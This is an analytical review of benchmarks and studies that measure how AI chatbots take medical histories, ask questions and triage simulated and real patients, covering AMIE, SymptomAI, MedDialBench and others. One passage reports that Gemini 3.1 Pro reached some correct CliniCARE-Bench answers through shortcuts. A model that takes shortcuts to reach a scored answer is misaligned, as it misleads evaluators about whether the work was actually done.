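Two competent doctors can assess the same patient differently, so a model might fail one of these tasks after an acceptable consultation. Some scoring rules in KlinikeBench make this likely. For example, a model gets credit for a topic only if it asks about it, even when the patient has already volunteered the answer. If the back-pain patient mentioned night sweats unprompted, a sensible doctor might move straight on to ask about travel, but a model that did the same would fail the task.

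The scoring program checks required actions just as literally. It looks only for the name of each required tool in the encounter log, so a different test that would have answered the same question earns no credit. The tools also include looking up records, making referrals and planning follow-up, so a missed action is not always a missed test. Some tests also produce no evidence, because the software only acknowledges a generic order. The step limit can affect the success rate too. On 50 tasks, Grok 4.7's strict success rate was 22% under the default limit and 50% under a limit of 45 steps, while its diagnostic accuracy was 78% under both.

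The checklist scores in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026) partly reflected limits in the chatbot's instructions. Six people without medical training played patients in 66 primary care cases, and three physicians checked which of the expected items the chatbot had asked about. The best version, which used detailed instructions and a reasoning mode, covered 72.3% of the items overall but only 45.3% of those about social history. It lost marks for following its instructions, which restricted social history to smoking and alcohol, while the checklists also covered subjects such as occupation.

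Lists of required questions can be made fairer. For *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models draft required questions from clinical guidelines, then had clinical experts review and filter them. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built on Chinese online consultations, assumes that several replies may be appropriate at the same point. It weights each criterion between −20 and 20, so a reply can lose marks for a harmful statement and gain more for an important question than for a minor one. Under strict success, by contrast, forgetting to ask about family history can be penalized as much as forgetting to ask about chest pain.

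However, overly strict lists of required actions can't explain the differences between models, since every model was tested against the same lists. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.3-codex were almost equally accurate, but Grok carried out all the required actions four times as often. Part of that gap may come from how well each model handled the software, but it is too large to dismiss as a difference in clinical preference.

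No one has scored clinicians on the same tasks. If experienced doctors passed 90% of them, a rate of 29.4% would be alarming, but if they passed only 40%, the lists would mostly explain the low rate. Until someone runs that comparison, strict success is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model's assessment would be unsafe.

A model can also pass a case despite a poor consultation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,235 transcripts in which stronger models had met every condition. On 50 tasks outside the training set, its coverage of required topics rose from 39.7% to 77.5%, its diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39%, and its strict success rate from zero to 8%. After further training, the model asked about all five required topics in a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, and passed. But later in the same conversation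 it produced garbled sentences, and it recorded a vague diagnosis with high confidence.

### Advice before questions

The order of questions and advice also matters. Hua and colleagues studied this with four short scripts, each opening with a vague message that could have a harmless explanation. One patient was the vomiting patient who had skipped a dose of insulin. The others were a 60-year-old with upper abdominal pain, a 25-year-old with chest pain, and a person with a sore leg who thought it might be a pulled muscle. In later messages, the patient with the sore leg reported swelling on one side after a long journey and use of hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot.

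The researchers gave the scripts to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once with no instruction and once with a short one. The instruction was to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician. It contained no facts about the four cases.

Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, compared with none when the instruction was included. Eight of the 12 uninstructed replies did include at least three questions relevant to urgency. But in the leg case, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything about the risk of a clot. A patient convinced by that advice might have stopped reading before reaching the questions.

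These scripts have the same weakness as a test that scores only the final diagnosis. The vomiting patient mentions the skipped insulin in the third message whatever the model has asked, and all three models then recognised the danger. To test whether the models would have discovered the danger through their own questions, Hua and colleagues replaced the script in two cases with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked, though they still inserted the patient's unsafe plans at fixed points.

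In the vomiting case, the diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of the three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the leg case, the long journey came up in all six runs. The models seem to have associated a sore calf with travel more readily than vomiting with diabetes. The instruction made them ask questions before advising, but did not ensure that they asked the most important one.

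The study is far too small to show that the instruction made the questioning worse, or to estimate how often models miss such facts. A model that discovered the diabetes half the time would still miss it in all three runs 12.5% of the time. The 12 first replies are not fully independent, because they come from three models responding to the same four patients. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once, scored the transcripts themselves without blinding, and did not compare the models with human clinicians. They included no patients whose problem really was minor, so the study can't show whether asking first would lead to unnecessary alarm.

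The study shows that current models can give home-care advice before they know enough to justify it, and that a short instruction can change this. Their final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction, so the study does not show that they usually miss emergencies. They also corrected a patient's explicitly unsafe plan in 8 of 9 runs without the instruction and in all 9 with it. In the one exception, the patient with abdominal pain planned to "drink and sleep", and the model wrongly assumed that the drink was water.

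### Other measures of the process

*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of a model's questions separately from its ability to diagnose. Its benchmark, MAQUE, has about 3,000 simulated patients from 21 medical departments. Each model interviews a patient for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 then makes the diagnosis from every transcript.

GPT-5 diagnosed 40.4% of cases correctly from the opening complaint alone and 85.2% from the full patient profile. It diagnosed 69.2% correctly from interviews by GPT-4o, the best questioner on this measure. GPT-4o's interviews produced almost two-thirds of the improvement seen with the full profile but obtained only 37.4% of the patients' facts, and no model obtained more than 38.5%. Many correct diagnoses must have rested on a small part of the available history, although a shorter history is not necessarily unsafe.

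MAQUE also scores how clear, coherent and empathetic the model is, and how many questions it asks. These scores can differ sharply from diagnostic accuracy. UltraMedical, a specialised medical model, had the highest empathy score (0.877 out of 1), but GPT-5 correctly diagnosed only 54.0% of cases from UltraMedical's interviews. Giving a model a checklist can also make it perform worse. In another experiment, telling GPT-4o-mini to cover the standard parts of a medical history reduced its coverage from 39.5% to 35.0% and its accuracy from 51.4% to 48.6%. Thawinwisan's detailed instructions increased coverage, so the effect probably depends on the model and the wording.

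Chouayfati and colleagues propose a way to check whether the questions support the diagnosis. Their dataset, MTDiag, links each symptom to a standard medical code, and a program assigns the same codes to the model's questions. The program can then compare the questions with the known symptoms of a disease. Let $S$ be a score for how well the questions covered those symptoms and $t$ a minimum that the evaluator chooses. The model gets credit only when

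$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the diagnosis is correct and } S \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An evaluator can also reject a correct diagnosis if the model never asked about a symptom that the disease always causes. A separate measure detects *anchoring*, in which all the questions concern a single suspected disease. In the headache example, the examiner who asked only about stress, screen time and hydration would fail on both this measure and the diagnosis.

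MTDiag's most useful addition is a scale of harm that separates recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's actual disease, delaying emergency care, and leaving out essential advice. Diagnosing tension headache in a patient with giant cell arteritis belongs to the second group, because the delay could blind the patient. In a plain accuracy score, this error would count the same as confusing two harmless kinds of headache.

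The symptom scores can penalize a good examiner, who asks some questions to rule out diseases the patient turns out not to have. Asking a patient with a headache about pain on chewing and loss of vision is the right way to check for giant cell arteritis. If the diagnosis is tension headache, MTDiag's precision measure would count both questions as irrelevant because neither symptom is typical of it. Chouayfati and colleagues also acknowledge that no clinical standard exists for how much evidence is enough, so the evaluator has to choose the threshold for premature closure. They have not yet used these measures to compare models.

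Efficiency scores can create a similar problem. In MedConsultBench, Qiao and colleagues multiply the share of necessary facts that a model obtained by 20 divided by the number of turns it took. This discourages aimless questions, but it could also reward a model for stopping too soon. A model that stops after ten turns with 40% of the facts scores 0.8, the same as one that takes all 20 turns and obtains 80%. The benchmark's scores for the whole consultation are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.76 for diagnosis alone to 0.64 with requirements for the process added, and to 0.52 with the full consultation included.

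Another approach is to grade the model's written reasoning, but a model can reason well about the evidence it has without ever requesting the rest. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, 91.1% of the reasoning samples reached a threshold for high quality, but the best of the 32 models had an overall accuracy of only 68.1%. The share of available information that a model requested correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.69), though this comparison between models doesn't prove that requesting more would have made any one of them more accurate. All 32 scored lower on weighing alternative diagnoses (43.6% on average) than on naming the disease (66.6%).

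Checking how models reach their answers can change which one looks best, even when there is no patient to interview. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench* gives models questions to investigate in hospital records, and it logs every search and calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the leaders on ordinary accuracy. When the evaluators excluded correct answers that it had reached through shortcuts, it fell below all but one of the systems built on Claude and on OpenAI's Codex.

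## How patients' answers change the result

A good question helps only if the patient's answer contains the relevant information. The simulated patients in most benchmarks know every fact in their script and report it truthfully when asked, but real patients may not. The constructed back-pain patient might answer a question about night sweats with "no, the bedroom's just warm", and might not think of cheese when asked about unusual food. If a message contains four questions, the patient may answer the first and skip the one about travel. A patient who says "it's probably the gardening" is playing down the problem, and one with limited English may reduce six weeks of symptoms to "back bad, long time". Patients can also misunderstand the result. They could take advice to see a doctor today "to rule out an infection" as reassurance that there is no infection.

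Hua and colleagues list medicines, travel, pregnancy, a weakened immune system and recent surgery as facts that patients may not recognise as important. Their scripts also suggest that a patient's wording affects what a model asks. The opening message "chest hurt" led all three uninstructed models to start with emergency warning signs and questions, whereas the message about a possible pulled muscle led to advice on treating a strain. Four scripts are too few to establish a pattern, but a patient who plays down a symptom could both leave out a fact and make the model less likely to ask for it.

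### Members of the public using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people without medical training assess symptoms when they use a model. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, covering conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

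The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and each group gave 600 responses.

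Participants had to say which service they needed and which medical conditions were relevant to that decision. The first question tests *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. The second is closer to diagnosis, but the scoring was more lenient than in most tests in this field, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

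The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's, which understates how much worse the model users did at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the model users'. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses to that question were right, and participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

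An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* called the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people experienced with such models had probably written the queries. The 94.9% is certainly a generous standard, since it comes from a static setting. The fall to below 34.5% also differs from the usual gathering loss, because a person rather than the model gave the final answer.

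### Where the conversations lost information

Bean and colleagues also searched each conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned. This divides the loss into two stages. The figures are the percentage of cases with at least one relevant condition:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, from the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Mentioned by the model during the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
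| Named by the participant in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

On average, success fell by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, and by at least 34 between the second and the third. The first fall depends on what participants told the model, what it asked and how it interpreted the replies. The second happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so better questions alone would not have prevented it. Participants repeated a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations in which the model had mentioned one, even assuming that every correct final answer came from such a conversation.

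Participants had little help in choosing among the models' suggestions, and their choices were only slightly better than random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were on the list. They may have left out some correct suggestions because they kept their answers short, rather than because they misunderstood. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so a participant who listed every suggestion would have scored higher.

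The researchers then read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Because the sample was small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

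Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, a typical sign of such a bleed. The model told one participant to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but the model had different evidence in each conversation. If it had asked both participants how the headache began, it would have had the same evidence.

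Other errors came from how the models handled what participants did say. In two conversations, the model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other.

Participants' habits also affected the results. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions. Another explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some participants corrected the model's mistakes. For example, when Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the participant steered it to the right conclusion.

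### Simulated users and human results

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants to find out whether a simulation would have predicted these results. They adapted GPT-4o's instructions from the simulated patient in CRAFT-MD and ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Their results also varied much less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

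A simulation that overestimates accuracy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. To test this, the researchers fitted a line to the human and simulated scores across the ten scenarios, separately for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated users scored 10 points higher, people did too. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01 with GPT-4o, −0.17 with Llama 3 and −0.01 with Command R+. Their margins of error, between 0.29 and 0.51, allow a weak relationship but rule out a slope of 1. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33.

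The models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using them. The researchers selected 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions and compared the models' scores with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

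### Acted illness and older models

The participants were acting, which could have made the task easier or harder. They had a written description of their symptoms that already put the important facts into words, although the researchers mixed in irrelevant details. But they felt no pain they could describe when the model asked a question, did not have to fear making a dangerous mistake, and were paid only £2.25. Settling the question would require interviews with people who are actually ill.

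The models are also old, since the researchers collected the conversations between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer systems will probably do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit. Greater medical knowledge seems least likely to fix the loss of accuracy between a model's suggestion and a person's final answer.

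A larger trial in China used newer models. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it aimed to recruit 6,360 people and used 48 short scenarios. Each participant first guessed the diagnosis and urgency without help, then answered again after consulting either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine. Comparing the two answers can show how much each tool improved a person's own judgement, which Bean and colleagues could not measure. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry does not include results.

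The trial's exclusion rules could complicate its comparison of DeepSeek with the search engine. The trial excludes people who took less than six minutes with DeepSeek or less than three with the search engine, and anyone who answered "don't know". These people may have gained little from the tool they used, and the higher minimum time for DeepSeek could remove more of them from the DeepSeek group.

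### Patients who withhold, deny or invent symptoms

Experiments with people show how much accuracy falls, but a simulated patient makes it easier to separate the effects of different patient behaviours. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) used a simulated patient to test five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model interviewed patients in the same 85 cases under 17 conditions, for a total of 7,225 conversations. The patient cooperated fully in one condition, had one difficult behaviour in ten, and had two in the other six.

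Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient from a script written for each case and behaviour. The models could ask questions for up to 20 turns but could not order examinations or tests. The researchers kept only cases that at least one model had diagnosed with a cooperative patient, which raises the starting accuracy. The table averages the five models' results:

| Patient's behaviour | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Models with a significant loss |
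|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates fully | 78.8 | – | – |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2 | +2.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Answers vaguely | 79.5 | +0.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Is reluctant to share information | 76.0 | −2.8 | 0 of 5 |
| Occasionally contradicts earlier answers | 75.8 | −3.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Partly misunderstands the symptoms | 73.0 | −5.9 | 1 of 5 |
| Is impatient | 72.2 | −6.6 | 1 of 5 |
| Dominates the conversation | 70.6 | −8.2 | 1 of 5 |
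| Withholds facts | 68.9 | −9.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Is in complete denial | 68.5 | −10.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5 | −22.4 | 5 of 5 |

When a patient withholds facts, a model can make a diagnosis that is reasonable given the incomplete information. In one case, a patient with haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, concealed bruising, swollen joints and a family history of the disease. The models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which fitted everything the patient had told them.

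Luo and colleagues conclude that false information reduces accuracy 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as missing information does. This is true of invented symptoms but not of denial, which they also class as false information and which reduced accuracy about as much as withholding facts did. The invented symptoms were also a particularly severe test, because in some scripts they were chosen to suggest a specific wrong disease. They might also have misled a doctor who had only the conversation to go on, but no doctors took the test.

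The total number of errors also depends on how often patients do each of these things. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60–81% of patients reported withholding relevant information from clinicians, and an estimate that patients exaggerate or invent symptoms in 15–50% of assessments, depending on the setting. Withholding could therefore cause more errors overall, even though it reduces accuracy less per case. But the benchmark's patients behave more extremely than many real ones. In one script, the patient initially hid 9 of 15 facts.

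Some combinations did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. If two behaviours $A$ and $B$ affect accuracy independently, the expected accuracy with both is

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_A \times \mathrm{Acc}_B}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{cooperative}}}.$$

For a patient who both withholds facts and invents symptoms, this gives an expected accuracy of 68.9 × 56.5 / 78.8, or about 49%, but the actual accuracy was 40.2%. Incoherent speech did not lower accuracy by itself, but when the patient also invented symptoms, accuracy was 40.9% instead of the expected 58%. In the three combinations without invented symptoms, accuracy was close to the expected figure.

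One case shows how withholding facts and giving false information can reinforce each other. The patient had a common form of vertigo in which moving the head triggers dizziness for about a minute. All five models diagnosed it when the patient did only one of these. When the patient did both, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The patient had exaggerated how long the episode lasted and withheld the facts that would have exposed the exaggeration. The fifth model, Qwen, avoided the error by asking whether the dizziness began when the patient rolled over in bed.

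Persistent questioning seems to recover some withheld facts. With a cooperative patient, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek usually asked questions for 17 or 18 turns, while Claude and Gemini usually took 9 to 11. When the patient withheld facts and dominated the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost 9.5 and 11.7 points, and Claude and Gemini lost 14.1 and 16.5. But Qwen, which usually took about 12 turns, lost only 5.9 points, so the number of questions can't be the whole explanation.

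### Fluency, education, occupation and emotion

MedRoundsQA, the benchmark by Mohamed and colleagues, also varies how the simulated patient talks while keeping the medical record the same. Accuracy rose with the patient's education and was about 7–8 percentage points higher for patients with medical training than for patients who could not read or write. Broken English lowered accuracy substantially, and fluent but non-native English lowered it less. Models were also less accurate with manual workers than with professionals. Whether the patient was anxious, calm or frustrated made only a modest difference, which varied between models.

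Mohamed and colleagues attribute these differences to communication style, but their instructions to the simulated patient also changed the length and content of its answers. A patient with an elementary education typically gave answers of one to three sentences, while one with medical training gave five to eight. The manual worker tended to play down symptoms unless they interfered with work. The two most educated patients could suggest possible diagnoses, and their sample answers mention an inflamed gallbladder. However, a general rule barred every patient from drawing medical conclusions, so it is unclear how often the educated patients did so. The differences in accuracy could therefore come from clearer language, longer answers or clues to the diagnosis.

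Answer length may also explain why unclear speech lowered accuracy in MedRoundsQA but not in MedDialBench. The incoherent patient in MedDialBench talked at length and revealed slightly more facts than the cooperative one. Luo and colleagues accept that this could be why accuracy did not fall. If so, patients with limited English may be at a disadvantage mainly because their short answers contain fewer facts. A model could then partly compensate by asking more specific follow-up questions.

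The models in MedRoundsQA rarely asked the questions needed to get facts from a patient who says little. In a sample of 300 cases, Mohamed and colleagues checked how often five models explicitly asked about the facts in each part of the record. The highest rates were 1.3% for lifestyle and risk factors and 3.7% for medical history and background. The true rates may be higher, because the method that matched questions to parts of the record could miss some. A talkative back-pain patient might mention the cheese while describing the trip, but a patient who gives short answers would probably mention it only if asked.

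### Why longer interviews helped little

Mohamed and colleagues found that longer interviews in MedRoundsQA soon stopped improving accuracy because later turns mostly added more questions of little diagnostic value. Only HuatuoGPT, of the models in that experiment, benefited meaningfully from a longer interview.

The researchers also reviewed 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong diagnosis. In 40%, the model hedged or recommended further investigation even though it had obtained enough evidence for a diagnosis. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. It gave too broad a diagnosis in 13% and no usable diagnosis in 9%. A consultation could have more than one of these faults.

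Extra turns would directly help only with the questions the model failed to ask, and only if it used the turns to ask them. Strict marking may explain some of the hedged answers. Clinicians who read 100 failed conversations also found other problems that more turns would not solve. In 57 conversations the model repeated itself or added nothing useful, and in 49 it stuck to an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence.

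The simulated patients could provide enough information for more accurate diagnoses than the models made. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient as five of the models. The physicians were right in 48% of cases on average after about seven turns, compared with 27% after about 12 turns for the models.

### Minimising remarks and triage

A model's answer can be scored as a correct diagnosis and still give the wrong advice about urgency. In one test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised probable early diabetic ketoacidosis but advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

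In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the service 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Half the versions included a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In 30 borderline cases, either of two neighbouring levels of urgency was acceptable. For these cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it, and Hua and colleagues note that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the acceptable range, so most of these shifts were between two acceptable answers. The remarks had no significant effect on clear-cut cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner.

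The study is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in 128 responses about four more obvious emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

The prompts also required the service to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five general models on similar cases and found that this format could create errors. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in 0–24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it in every trial when they could answer freely. Two Claude models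 were right every time in both formats. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself. When they used the original study's exact prompts, removing the restrictions improved some models' advice and worsened others'. In both studies, the models had to judge urgency from a single message, without asking the patient any follow-up questions.

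## Results with real patients

In three studies published in 2026, models questioned people about their own complaints: patients with an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic, users of a fitness app, and patients at vertigo clinics in China. All three scored the diagnosis the model gave, not what the patient concluded from it. None also tested the model on complete records of the same patients, so the studies measure accuracy in conversation but not how much accuracy is lost when the model has to interview the patient.

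### AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic

AMIE had previously interviewed actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) tried it with real patients from April to November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, a practice with about 40,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

Patients could take part if they had booked an urgent visit about a single complaint and the clinic's triage staff had decided they did not need emergency care. They had to be adults whose primary language was English, with an account on the clinic's online portal and a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints.

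The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by telephone to take part. Of the 114 who began a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it. Twelve did not finish because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. The other two were found during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that was not evident from the complaint in their chart. Two of the 100 did not attend their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis.

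Unlike the version that interviewed actors, this one used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model given detailed instructions but no extra medical training. As it asked questions, it kept a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis and a list of missing information. Before giving its assessment, it summarised the history and invited the patient to correct it. The system had become slow after 50 encounters, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but about 50 patients per model were too few to detect anything but a large difference.

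Each patient chatted with AMIE by text from home, up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched by screen sharing. The physician could stop the chat if it seemed likely to cause harm, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The research staff then sent the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, to the clinician who would see the patient.

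Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then looked for it in AMIE's list, counting a very close diagnosis as a match. AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), among its first three for 73 (74.5%) and among its first seven for 88 (90%). The 56% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

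A laboratory test, scan or other test had confirmed the final diagnosis for only 46 of the patients. For the other 52, the diagnosis was based on a clinician's judgement, often because the complaint cleared up before anyone needed to investigate it. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these 52, but the difference was not significant.

The clinicians' diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE's either. The clinicians returned 60 surveys about the visits, 44 of them for visits where they had been able to read the transcript or summary beforehand. They found it helpful for preparing in 33 of those 44, and in 25 they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. If AMIE's list influenced a diagnosis that a clinician entered in the chart, the internists could have adopted that diagnosis as the reference without seeing the list.

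### What happened during AMIE's interviews

Brodeur and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade AMIE's list of working diagnoses after every turn to track its accuracy through each conversation. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis on the list, accuracy was already much higher after the first turn than in the others, and it improved as AMIE asked more questions. In the others, further questions did not improve accuracy. Extra turns had also done little to improve it in the simulated interviews.

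AMIE's confidence also rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its diagnoses were right, so a clinician who received the list could not have used that confidence to decide which diagnoses to trust.

Eight physicians, three per case, rated the conversations and found few gaps in the histories. They judged the family history inadequate in four of the 98 cases, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one. In 43 cases AMIE left out the family history, which would have lost it marks on a fixed checklist, but the physicians considered the omission acceptable.

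The same physicians compared AMIE's differential diagnoses and management plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading the health record as well as AMIE's transcript. However, the researchers shortened the longer list in each case to the length of the other, which usually meant removing some of AMIE's suggestions.

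No supervisor had to stop a chat. In the preprint, supervisors spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms of a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. Since the clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise one.

### The version in *The Lancet*

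A notice by Google's Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the journal publication on October 8, 2026. The main results did not change. *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk* (Campbell, 2026) also reports 98 patients, the 90% figure and 33 helpful summaries out of 44.

The clearest difference is in the supervisors' corrections. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, twice the number in the preprint, and noted one made-up statement. In *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, Yesil (2026) calls the additions frequent, which is hard to reconcile with six chats out of about 100.

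AMIE's first seven suggestions included the patient's diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Campbell also writes that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time, which is the figure for all seven suggestions.

### SymptomAI and five styles of interview

The Boston study had no group that used a different kind of chatbot, so it can't show whether AMIE's questions improved its diagnoses. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, made that comparison by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom-checking agent. The users described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The agent ran on Google's Gemini, and only its instructions differed between the five groups:

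| Version | How it ran the conversation | Top-5 accuracy (%) | *p*-value against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User-led | Discussed health topics, with no instruction to interview | About 47 or 59 (see below) | – |
| 2. Fixed questions | Asked a set list of standard history questions | 77.5 (2 and 3 together) | 0.003 |
| 3. Flexible questions | Used the same list but could skip irrelevant questions | 77.5 (2 and 3 together) | below 0.001 |
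| 4. Free, with live updates | Chose its own questions and gave possible diagnoses at every turn | 72.1 (4 and 5 together) | 0.003 |
| 5. Free, with a final list | Chose its own questions and gave diagnoses only at the end | 72.1 (4 and 5 together) | 0.022 |

The reference diagnoses came from the users, who were asked in the app, at the start and again two weeks later, whether a healthcare provider had diagnosed them. Only 1,228 (9%) reported a diagnosis, so the results don't directly measure accuracy for the other 12,689. Some users may also have been diagnosed before they opened the chat, and could have described their symptoms in words they had picked up from their doctor.

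Physicians reviewed a random sample of 517 of the 1,228 conversations, and an automatic grader scored all of them. According to the automatic grader, the agent's first five diagnoses included the reported one in 77.7% of cases. Breda and colleagues also collected 1,509 conversations from a general panel of US adults, who had a different mix of illnesses, and accuracy was 72.6%. The agent's performance was therefore not limited to people who wear a fitness tracker.

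### How much the questions helped

Breda and colleagues report that the four interviewing versions were on average "27.57% higher" in accuracy than the user-led one, without specifying whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. The interviewing versions averaged about 75%, so the user-led version scored about 47% if the difference is in percentage points, or about 59% (16 points lower) if it is relative.

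Judging by the *p*-values, the gain is more likely to be about 28 percentage points, but this is an inference from incomplete figures. If the 517 reviewed conversations were split about equally, each version had roughly 100. Versions 4 and 5 averaged 72%, and a rise from 59% to 72% would give a *p*-value of about 0.05, which is weaker evidence than the reported values of 0.003 and 0.022. A rise from 47% to 72% would give a value below 0.001, which a correction for multiple comparisons could have raised to roughly the reported level.

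On either reading, instructing a model to interview the user made its diagnoses considerably more accurate. This is the best evidence from people with real complaints that the questions matter, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in their illnesses. It also helps explain the poor results in Bean and colleagues' study, where participants led the conversations. The size of the gain may be different for current chatbots, because the user-led version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, without special instructions, and a newer model may ask more questions unprompted.

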